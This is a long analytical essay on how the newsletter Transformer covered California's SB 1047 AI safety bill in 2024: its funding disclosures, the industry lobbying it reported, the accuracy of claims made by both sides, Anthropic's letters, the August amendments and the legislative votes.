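# Transformer newsletter, July to September 2024: coverage of California's SB 1047 and its veto

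## The newsletter and the bill in the summer of 2024

Transformer is a newsletter about AI policy and the AI industry. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist based in London, opened it to the public in 2024. From July to September that year, its coverage included a fight in California over Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill to make developers of the largest AI models test them and take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry before the veto.

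### Hashim and the money behind Transformer

Hashim studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, according to *Shakeel Hashim*, his profile page on the charity-pledge site Giving What We Can. He then worked in business and technology journalism at News UK, the finance site Finimize and the tech site Protocol, and as a news editor at The Economist. Talking Biz News reported his move from The Economist to the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he ran communications. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity.

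For about a year before the public launch, Hashim sent a private weekly summary to several hundred people in government, academia and non-profits. In his launch statement, he described the public version as "unashamedly opinionated", on the model of The Economist, and said that AI needs regulation and its companies need more scrutiny. He also disclosed his conflicts of interest. He had advised many AI safety organisations on communications, and he was a journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme that supports reporters covering AI. Tarbell's support allowed him to make the newsletter free. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety research and advocacy, partly funded Tarbell. Hashim said neither organisation had any control over what he wrote, "but the potential for bias is there".

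Grant records confirm this. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended an award to Training for Good, the organisation that then ran the fellowship. Open Philanthropy originally listed the award as $575,000, and Good Ventures' *Training for Good* (2023) now lists it as $999,000 after an update. The foundation filed the award under its work to build the community of people concerned with global catastrophic risks. So the programme that supported Hashim had a funder with a declared interest in the subject of SB 1047, which readers could have learned from the launch statement.

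A second tie came out in September 2025, when Hashim quoted a member of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and had supported SB 1047. Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do* disclosed that the newsletter's publisher, Tarbell, "receives funding from the Future of Life Institute". The institute's *2024 Grants* lists both Tarbell and Encode, a youth advocacy group that was one of the bill's official sponsors.

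This second tie probably did not exist while the bill was under consideration. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) puts the grant at $150,000 and assigns it to Tarbell Grants, a scheme that pays outside journalists for reporting projects. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also dates the Institute's support to 2024, but neither source gives a month. In *38.4*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, Hashim told Filan (2025) that Tarbell had "just launched" the grants scheme. They spoke shortly before the November 2024 election, some weeks after the veto. The money was for the scheme, not the newsletter, though Hashim was by then a grants director at Tarbell as well as a resident journalist.

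In 2024 Transformer disclosed its funding once, at the start, and mostly did not repeat the disclosure. The weekly issues mention Tarbell in passing: on 5 July Hashim listed the new job of a "fellow Tarbell journalist-in-residence", and on 26 July he gave a Tarbell email address. On 19 July he listed an Open Philanthropy call for proposals on AI governance without noting that the foundation helped fund his residency. The omission was minor, as the call was a small item in a long list. But three weeks later he faulted a critic of SB 1047 for not mentioning her own investors in an op-ed, so he expected such disclosure from others. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), written once the newsletter had a staff, promises a disclosure in any story that reports on a funder.

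The argument over Tarbell's money has since grown. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI complained to NBC News about a Tarbell fellow's article because it discussed the Future of Life Institute. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell's director replied that the centre never directs coverage. Tani found no instance of a funder steering a story, though he thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. There is also no sign that anyone told Hashim what to write in the summer of 2024. His stated views and his earlier job explain the slant of the coverage well enough.

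### What an issue contained

Hashim told Filan that he wanted the weekly digest to be as comprehensive and as fast to read as possible, with about a sentence on each item and a little more on the big ones. His readers included AI researchers, journalists and "quite a lot of policymakers". Each issue opened with a few "Top stories", followed by "The discourse", which quoted people arguing about AI, and "Policy", which covered governments and legislatures. "Influence" covered lobbying, open letters, polls and think-tank papers. "Industry" covered products, chips and fundraising, "Moves" listed job changes, and "Best of the rest" held the remaining items. Items headed "On Transformer" pointed to separate reports and opinion pieces, most of them by Hashim and a few by other journalists.

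Where an item sat in this order is a fair guide to how much weight Hashim gave it that week.

| Issue (2024) | Lead story | Where SB 1047 stood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | A hacker's 2023 break-in at OpenAI | "Influence": the campaigns against the bill and its passage through a committee |
| 12 July | Republican platform promises to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI | "Influence": summary of Hashim's own report on industry opposition |
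| 19 July | Donald Trump picks JD Vance as running mate | "Influence": one item, on a leading advocate's business interests |
| 26 July | Meta releases its Llama 3.1 models | Second top story (Anthropic's objections), plus a poll in "Influence" |
| 2 August (3 August in the archive) | "Commerce votes" comes first in the subtitle | Absent from the subtitle |
| 9 August | SB 1047 | Lead, as "the week's big story" |
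| 16, 23 and 30 August | No issue | No issue |
| 6 September | OpenAI's fundraising at a reported $100 billion valuation | Third top story: academics urge Newsom to sign |
| 13 September | OpenAI releases its o1 models | Third top story: AI company employees endorse the bill |
| 20 September | A United Nations advisory body reports on AI | Second top story: Newsom voices doubts |
| 27 September | Three senior figures leave OpenAI | Second top story: endorsements before the deadline |

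Transformer often covered SB 1047 that summer but rarely led with it. The subtitle of the 2 August issue was about votes in the US Senate's Commerce Committee, company earnings and "commitment issues". In the other nine Friday issues, the bill led once and was among the top stories five more times. In the first three issues of July, it appeared only in the "Influence" section, far down the newsletter. OpenAI led four times. On 9 August, Hashim wrote that the bill was "once again" the big story, though none of his four July issues had opened with it.

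Hashim did give the bill more room as the governor's decision approached. It was a lobbying item at the start of July, but by September it was regularly among the top stories. The separate articles probably did more than the digest to establish the impression of heavy coverage. Hashim told Filan that he had done "quite a lot of reporting" on the bill and the lobbying against it, and he singled out a September article on misleading claims by its opponents as the piece that drew attention. But only the first of the six separate articles that Transformer published between 10 July and 6 August was mainly about SB 1047. The others covered Facebook ads against AI regulation, Kamala Harris's record on AI, the safety promises that companies had made to the White House, the Senate committee votes, and bot-like accounts praising the United Arab Emirates.

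### Four weeks without an issue

Transformer published no weekly issues between 9 August and 6 September. Hashim had announced that he would take a break to travel and work on other projects. The newsletter's archive shows no separate reports from those weeks either.

The timing was unlucky because the bill changed more in those four weeks than at any other point in the summer. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported on 19 August that SB 1047 had cleared its last Assembly committee with significant changes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions dated 19 and 22 August. The full Assembly approved the bill on 28 August, Ghaffary reported that evening in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (2024).

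When Hashim returned, he covered all this in half a sentence, writing that the legislature had "overwhelmingly passed the bill last week". None of the four September digests explained the amendments. On 26 July he had reported that Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, wanted the bill's proposed state oversight office removed. Someone who read only the weekly issues would have reached September without learning that it had been removed. The last September digest came out two days before the veto, which Transformer covered in its 4 October issue.

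### SB 1047 in early July 2024

By July, when Hashim was writing about it, the bill had already been rewritten several times. It applied to "covered models". Under the definition quoted in Orrick (2024), a law firm's summary from 19 July, these were models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The March version, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, had no cost test and also covered any model expected to perform about as well as one above the computing threshold, so it could have applied to cheaper models as the technology improved. The $100 million threshold excluded small companies unless they could spend that much, and PYMNTS's *California Lawmakers Advance AI Regulation Bill Amid Industry Backlash* noted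 in July that no existing model reached it.

The bill addressed "critical harm" that a covered model had caused or made possible. This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of comparable gravity. It also included harm by a model acting with little human supervision, but only if, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explained, the model's conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The bill did not cover deepfakes, biased hiring software or everyday fraud.

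According to Tech Policy Press (2024), before training a model a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly and fully, and had to have a written safety and security protocol. The protocol, which was central to the bill, had to set out tests and safeguards that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. How demanding that phrase was became one of the main disputes of the summer. In an interview that Hashim quoted on 9 August, Senator Wiener said the bill was "not about guaranteeing that your model is not going to cause harm" and required only a reasonable evaluation and reasonable steps to reduce any real risk found.

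After training, the developer had to assess the model before using it commercially or releasing it, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and, from 2028, required developers to have outside auditors check their compliance. The shutdown duty worried people who release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because a company cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. By July the text limited the duty to copies that the developer still controlled.

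California's Attorney General would enforce the bill. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive developers' compliance reports and issue guidance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened these provisions in June. Its amendments placed the Division under a Board of Frontier Models, let the Division revise the definition of a covered model from 2027, and added the audits. They also deleted an exemption that let a developer avoid most duties by determining in advance that its model was not dangerous. The bill would also set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

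The Attorney General could sue over a breach of the safety duties even if nobody had been harmed. Critics called this "pre-harm enforcement". Their dislike of it is understandable, because a company could face penalties over a protocol the state considered inadequate, for a model that had hurt no one. It is also understandable that the bill's supporters thought it essential, because a law against mass-casualty events that takes effect only after the event gives the public little beyond whatever deterrence the prospect of a lawsuit provides.

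In California a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that promote it. SB 1047 had three: Encode, then called Encode Justice; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; and Economic Security Project Action, a group concerned with corporate power. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists only Democrats among the legislators who put their names to the bill. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and by early July it had also cleared the Assembly's privacy and Judiciary committees.

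The bill still had to pass the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills would cost the state and often changes or stops them, and then the full Assembly. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate would also have to vote again. All of this had to happen by 31 August, and Newsom would then have a month to sign or veto the bill. After the lopsided Senate vote, opponents had little hope of success through the committees alone, and by the first week of July the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator had begun to campaign publicly against the bill.

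## The campaigns for and against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opened a website called "Stop SB 1047" that urged Californians to contact their representatives. Transformer reported this on 5 July, along with a letter against the bill that Y Combinator had organised among startup founders. More than 130 founders signed, according to Local News Matters, and warned that the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech". Meta and Google also wrote to lawmakers, and Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) pointed out that the companies said little about the bill's protections for employees who report dangers.

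Both a16z and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies. On 19 June, a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with its partner Anjney Midha, who called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". Midha argued that big technology firms, unlike startups, have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape a law's definitions.

Hashim checked that account in a report of 10 July, which Transformer summarised two days later. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill or members of trade groups that were, such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The Assembly Judiciary Committee listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill changed, and Meta as having "concerns". This is good evidence against the capture theory, since the supposed beneficiaries did not want the bill. It is weaker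 evidence of what each company thought, because a firm can disagree with its trade group about one bill. The Nation (2024) reported in August that none of the major AI companies supported SB 1047, and that some let their trade associations speak for them.

Hashim then went through Facebook's advertising records. In Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, he reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that can keep its donors secret, had spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 ads between February and June. Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw them. The ads warned that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. They named no bill, and their template letter complained of "anti-innovation legislation in Washington", so they are weak evidence about the campaign against SB 1047.

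Meta's known funding of the group was also older than the headline implied. Meta gave it $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, but the source of another $47.5 million in 2021–22 is unknown. The group's chief executive replied that its campaign was about the Chinese threat to American technology, and Meta did not comment. The sum was small compared with the "tens of millions" that Meta later put into a political committee against state AI rules, according to Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation*.

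In early August, the bill's opponents gained some well-known allies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticised the bill in Fortune, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, told Wiener that it "would not be good for our state". Transformer looked for the interests behind both criticisms. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $100 million from investors including a16z, which her op-ed should have disclosed but did not. In September, Transformer cited a Wired profile reporting that Martin Casado, an a16z partner, had played a key role in founding the company.

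The case against Lofgren was weaker. Google was her biggest donor, and Casado had made her letter public on Twitter. Hashim inferred from this that a16z had "perhaps" helped to write or distribute the letter, but he offered no other evidence. The opposition also extended well beyond people with a stake in a16z or Google. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, pointed to a letter from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California.

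On 20 September, Transformer cited a Pluribus News estimate that opponents had spent more than $5 million lobbying against the bill. Hashim did not break the figure down or give one for supporters, so it shows that industry fought hard but not by how much it outspent the other side. After the veto, Casado complained that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*.

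### The article accusing a16z of lying

That same week, Hashim published *Lies and deception* with Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who had also covered the bill for The Nation. They accused a16z of running its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies", and described how Li and several members of Congress repeated the claims, Nancy Pelosi cited Li and those members, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

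a16z did not respond to Hashim and Lovely's request for comment, but it had already made its case in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer on 2 August (a16z, 2024). The letter answered Wiener (2024), who on 1 July had accused both a16z and Y Combinator of distortion in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The bill's wording on the relevant dates supports much, but not all, of what Hashim and Lovely wrote.

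Midha falsely claimed that the bill required developers to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", and Hashim and Lovely pointed out that the text expressly distinguished this from full or practical certainty.

But Hashim and Lovely were also wrong to write that the bill "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. The April text, California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), referred to developers who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, which is much closer to proving a negative. Developers also had to make this judgement before the model existed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called this confusing when the committee deleted the exemption that depended on it.

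By August, a16z had switched to a more modest and better argument. In its letter, it acknowledged the disclaimer about certainty but objected that the bill did not explain what lower level of confidence would be enough. Others kept making the stronger claim. On 6 September, after the standard had been lowered to "reasonable care", CalChamber (2024) still told Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees".

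Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". Hashim and Lovely called this false, and quoted Wiener as saying that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown requirement did not apply to models outside the developer's control.

The June amendment made the text less clear. The earlier version covered computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of a computing-cluster operator. The new one defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the last item mentions control, and a16z argued that developers would therefore have to be able to shut down any covered model, wherever it was.

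I think the opposite reading is more natural, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer would fall outside the duty. But a16z's reading was not a lie, and in August the legislature added the missing words about control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) was otherwise hard on the opponents but called this claim "more ambiguous" than the rest.

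A better argument than the kill switch was that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model with open weights. According to Brookings, a committed person could strip the safeguards from the best open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Some of the bill's supporters would have welcomed such a verdict. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and open-source pioneer, had told Transformer that releasing powerful open-weight models was like giving away a bomb with no way to defuse it.

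Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Until August, however, the bill would have required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms their model might reasonably cause and how far their safety protocol might fall short. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have counted.

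The claim by a16z was more careful. It said the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability", which was literally true. Hashim and Lovely criticized it for omitting that this applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. They did not tell their readers that the liability came from a perjury clause, or that the legislature had replaced it with a civil penalty a month earlier. In its letter, a16z largely accepted Wiener's account of perjury but argued that requiring sworn statements about uncertain future risks would lead lawyers to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. This argument seems right to me, though the harm it describes is much less serious than founders going to prison.

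Wiener answered the charge that the bill would burden startups by pointing to its $100 million threshold. a16z replied that many startups had raised more than $100 million, but raising that much is different from spending it on computing power for one model. The firm was right that the bill set no minimum cost for a new covered model created by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing one. The threshold for this was instead 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. According to Brookings, the final bill set a minimum of $10 million for fine-tuning.

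In the rest of its argument, a16z misread the bill. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the bill defined a developer as someone who had trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds. a16z also said that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4 were already over the 3 × 10^25 threshold, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning, and the compute figures for those models were for training from scratch.

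The interviewer in a16z's June piece went further and claimed that the bill would have treated a 1990s Macintosh G4 as a national security threat. The claim confused a computer's speed with the total work done in training. At a billion operations a second, a computer would need about three billion years to reach 10^26 operations. Startups might still have suffered indirectly, for example if a court shut down a model that their products relied on.

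**NIST guidance.** In August, Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told Hashim and Lovely that both claims were wrong. NIST had published some guidance, a risk management framework, in January 2023.

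The other half of the claim probably came from an old draft. Until June, the bill defined a term, "covered guidance", that included guidance from NIST. The Assembly's privacy committee removed it, and Wiener accepted the change at the hearing that CalMatters transcribed. In its letter, a16z made a fair, related point that nobody had agreed on standard tests for AI safety. Hashim's 9 August issue included a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that evaluations alone could not establish whether a model was safe.

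Hashim and Lovely were right that a16z made false claims. It is harder to establish whether the firm lied, because that depends on what its partners believed. The article's best evidence that it did comes from an earlier dispute. In 2023, a16z told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models work inside, had been "resolved". Casado later retracted this claim but left it pinned to the top of his Twitter page.

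Wiener's letter of correction also contained an error. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". As Brookings explained, the bill let the Attorney General act before any harm occurred until the August amendments. Hashim quoted Wiener's letter in two July issues and again in September, but never mentioned the error.

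### Objections on the merits

Hashim and Lovely conceded that there was a reasonable case against SB 1047 and named the journalist Timothy Lee and the policy analyst Dean Ball as good-faith critics. They complained in their article that the debate ignored substance, but did not say what Lee or Ball had argued. Other critics had made serious objections, and the bill's supporters had answers to some of them.

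The most basic objection was that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate the models. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", and a16z pointed out that federal law already bans biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, which also sponsored the bill, had answered this objection at a town hall that Hashim covered in Transformer's *Wiener*. A law against mass murder will not deter a terrorist group planning it, he said, so for some risks it makes no sense to wait and prosecute afterwards. I find this convincing for the catastrophes the bill named, but it would be much less convincing for everyday fraud.

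A more technical problem was that the original developer remained responsible for versions of its model that others had fine-tuned, up to a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly's privacy committee strongly supported the bill but doubted that this was workable. It noted that, according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behaviour. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly and still have little idea what it would do after someone else had retrained it. The committee's remedy was to leave the threshold to the proposed state office, which only postponed the problem.

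Critics also doubted that a state should be regulating AI at all. On 26 July, Transformer quoted Teresa Hutson of Microsoft, who warned that fifty different sets of state rules would make business "impossible". Wiener had written on 1 July that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does. In its letter a month later, a16z replied that nothing in the bill limited its reach to companies with a connection to California, and argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states. The definition of a developer in the June version did not mention California, so Wiener was describing how he expected the law to work more than what the definition said.

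### The supporters

In early August, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, joined Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in a letter supporting the bill, addressed to Newsom and other California lawmakers. They called the bill "remarkably light-touch" and said that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. That comparison leaves out existing negligence law, which Wiener himself had stressed when he told startups that anyone harmed by their models could already sue them. In September, Transformer reported a larger academic letter for the bill, again signed by Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig. Other professors opposed the bill, so neither side could claim that experts in general agreed with it.

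More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill in the second week of September. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. I think this was the most telling endorsement, because the signatories knew how testing worked in practice and those still employed were contradicting their companies or their companies' trade groups. But they were a small share of the industry's staff, and the feasibility of testing does not settle whether the bill's liability rules were sound.

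The celebrity endorsements carried political weight but reflected little expertise. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, as did the National Organization for Women and Fund Her. In the last week before the deadline, Transformer reported that more than 125 Hollywood figures, including J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, had urged Newsom to sign. Actors had good reason to worry about AI copies of their faces and voices, but SB 1047 did not cover those, and Newsom had signed separate bills on them the week before.

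Hashim was quicker to look for interests among opponents than among supporters. He mentioned a campaign donation when Lofgren came out against the bill, but when Elon Musk endorsed it, Transformer listed him among the "notable endorsements" without mentioning that he owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, or that he was suing OpenAI at the time. Musk may still have been sincere, and his own company might have had to comply with the bill.

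Hashim also gave the polls little scrutiny. On 26 July, he reported that 59% of Californian voters supported SB 1047 and 20% opposed it, without naming the pollster. On 9 August, he reported that "65% of Californians support the bill as currently written", a finding by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI. He did not say who had paid for either poll or how the questions were worded.

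The wording of the questions matters a great deal, because very few respondents could have read the bill and most would have been reacting to the pollster's description. People will probably like a law that makes companies test for catastrophic risks more than one that lets the state fine software developers, though both descriptions fit SB 1047. The polls are reasonable evidence that Californians liked the general idea, but little evidence of whether voters had a view on "the bill as currently written". Hashim later reported a poll in which 75% of Latino voters supported the bill, and another suggesting that voters would blame Newsom for a future AI disaster if he vetoed it, again without including the questions.

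The most serious conflict-of-interest charge against a supporter of the bill concerned Dan Hendrycks. He runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors, and he had helped shape its text. In July, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that helps others assess the risks of their AI systems. The bill required audits, so he appeared to be promoting a law that could bring his company customers. Hendrycks replied that the article was "full of misrepresentations and errors", and that Gray Swan did not intend to offer the kind of audit the bill required. Transformer covered the charge and his reply on 19 July, and reported a week later that he was divesting his stake.

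Hendrycks's reply did not remove the conflict, since a company can change its plans once a law creates a market. Selling his stake removed most of it, and he deserves credit for doing so quickly. Hashim also deserves some credit for covering a story that hurt the side he favoured. But in September, Hashim and Lovely cited Hendrycks, "an accomplished AI researcher", as their example of an AI expert who had helped to write the bill. Their article criticised Li for failing to disclose her investors, yet it did not mention Gray Swan or that Hendrycks's organisation had sponsored the bill.

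## Anthropic's letters, the amendments, the votes and the veto

Anthropic joined neither campaign. On 23 July 2024 it wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature rewrote large parts of it. Anthropic (2024) accepted the supporters' main premise, that AI systems would probably soon be able to cause catastrophes and that companies had too little incentive to guard against this. It disagreed with the supporters about what the state should do before anything had gone wrong.

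### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", under which each developer of a very expensive model would have a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have some incentive to make it effective. Anthropic already had a similar document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic concluded that the field was too young for the state to dictate what a protocol should contain, and that officials who had never built such a model might well enforce the wrong precautions.

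Anthropic therefore proposed to replace most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. The state could step in before harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the misuse, but a developer can train an AI system to refuse such requests.

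The laptop comparison is a good answer to a16z's Anjney Midha, who wanted no liability for model developers. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, though, so lawsuits are a weaker deterrent when the possible damage is far greater than that. Anthropic also saw an advantage in letting sceptics "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. But the victims of a mass-casualty attack would also bear the risk, and they would have had no say in the choice.

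Transformer reported on 26 July that Anthropic "came out against SB 1047 in its current form". The item gave Anthropic's main requests accurately, and the company had written that it did not support the current text. But Hashim left out that Anthropic had headed its letter "Support if Amended" and had promised its support if the legislature made every change. This was a friendlier position than Google's, which was to oppose the bill unless it changed, but a reader of the digest could easily have taken the two companies for allies. Still, the promise committed Anthropic to little, because the list of changes was long and the company said it "may or may not support the bill" if it got only some of them.

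### The amendments of 15 August

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments Wiener had proposed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, described each amendment in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the changes he described and lists the complaints Anthropic still had afterwards.

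| Anthropic's request | The amended bill | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division, but the state's Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks and the Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine | Partly |
| Drop perjury and criminal penalties | Developers file a "statement of compliance" with the Attorney General, and the bill creates no new crime | Yes |
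| Limit pre-harm enforcement | Civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, but court orders remain possible earlier | Mostly |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance", and the protocol's quality counts | Yes |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | A fixed threshold of $10 million | Partly |
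| Publish redacted protocols | Developers publish them and send them to the Attorney General | Yes |
| Remove uniform pricing rules | Removed | Yes |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | No |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report incidents | Still 72 hours | No |
| Restrict whistleblower rules to developers' own employees | Lighter duties for contractors, but the rules still cover them | Mostly not |

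The change to "reasonable care" affected the whole bill. Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It is the usual test in negligence cases, so courts know how to apply it. The 10% rule for fine-tuning would have mattered most for the largest models. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, Anthropic's version would have exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on altering it. The legislature set the limit at $10 million.

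Wiener's amendments also strengthened parts of the bill. The old Division could only have advised auditors, whereas the Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for them. The California Legislature's summaries of successive versions show that the first annual audits were also moved up from 2028 to 2026. The penalties, however, were in one respect softer than Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic would have let the state penalise a developer for failing to publish a protocol even if no harm followed. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to order publication but could collect a civil penalty only if the failure led to harm or an imminent risk.

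The amendments match Anthropic's requests closely enough to suggest that its letter had a good deal of influence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* names Anthropic among the stakeholders to whom Wiener was responding. a16z had also attacked the perjury clause, and startups had complained about the pricing rules. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the bill now had more "flexibility and clarity" but that "substantial problems with the underlying construct" remained.

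### Anthropic's letter to Newsom

On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sent Newsom the company's opinion of the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) described it as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said it believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

Amodei saw the greatest benefit in the protocols. Several leading companies already had one, but others had none or were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. The bill would make each developer adopt a protocol and tell the truth about it. It would also tie the developer's liability to the protocol's quality, which would give companies a reason to study what harm their models could do and to invest in the science of preventing it.

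His main worry was that auditors might bring back pre-harm enforcement. Developers would not have to take an auditor's advice, but auditors would check compliance with every part of the bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care, under rules written by a state agency. He also thought the Attorney General could overreach in using the power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He expected the remaining burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

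Amodei never wrote that Anthropic supported the bill, but what he did write is strong evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would cripple AI development. Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill and had asked for a lighter one. It did have less to lose than some rivals, because it already had a protocol, and a law requiring one would have been a larger burden on companies that did not.

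Amodei also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition. He thought they had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". The amendments support his view, because the legislature removed the perjury clause and the pricing rules in August without giving up the bill's main purpose. It could have done so in the spring, before opponents had built a campaign around them.

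### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the count as 41 to 9, Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave 41 to 7, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave 49 to 15. Assembly members can add or change their votes after the first count if the result stays the same, so the reporters probably saw an unfinished tally.

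The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to both Bloomberg Law's report and the announcement by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so opposition had grown even as the text became milder.

The 6 September issue of Transformer, the first after the summer break, gave no vote counts. It also did not mention Anthropic's second letter, so the July report that the company had come out against the bill went uncorrected. Hashim's statement that the bill had passed "overwhelmingly" is fair if one counts only the members who voted. But overriding a veto takes two thirds of all members in each house. The bill had enough votes for that in the Senate but was six short in the 80-seat Assembly, so Newsom could veto it with little risk of an override.

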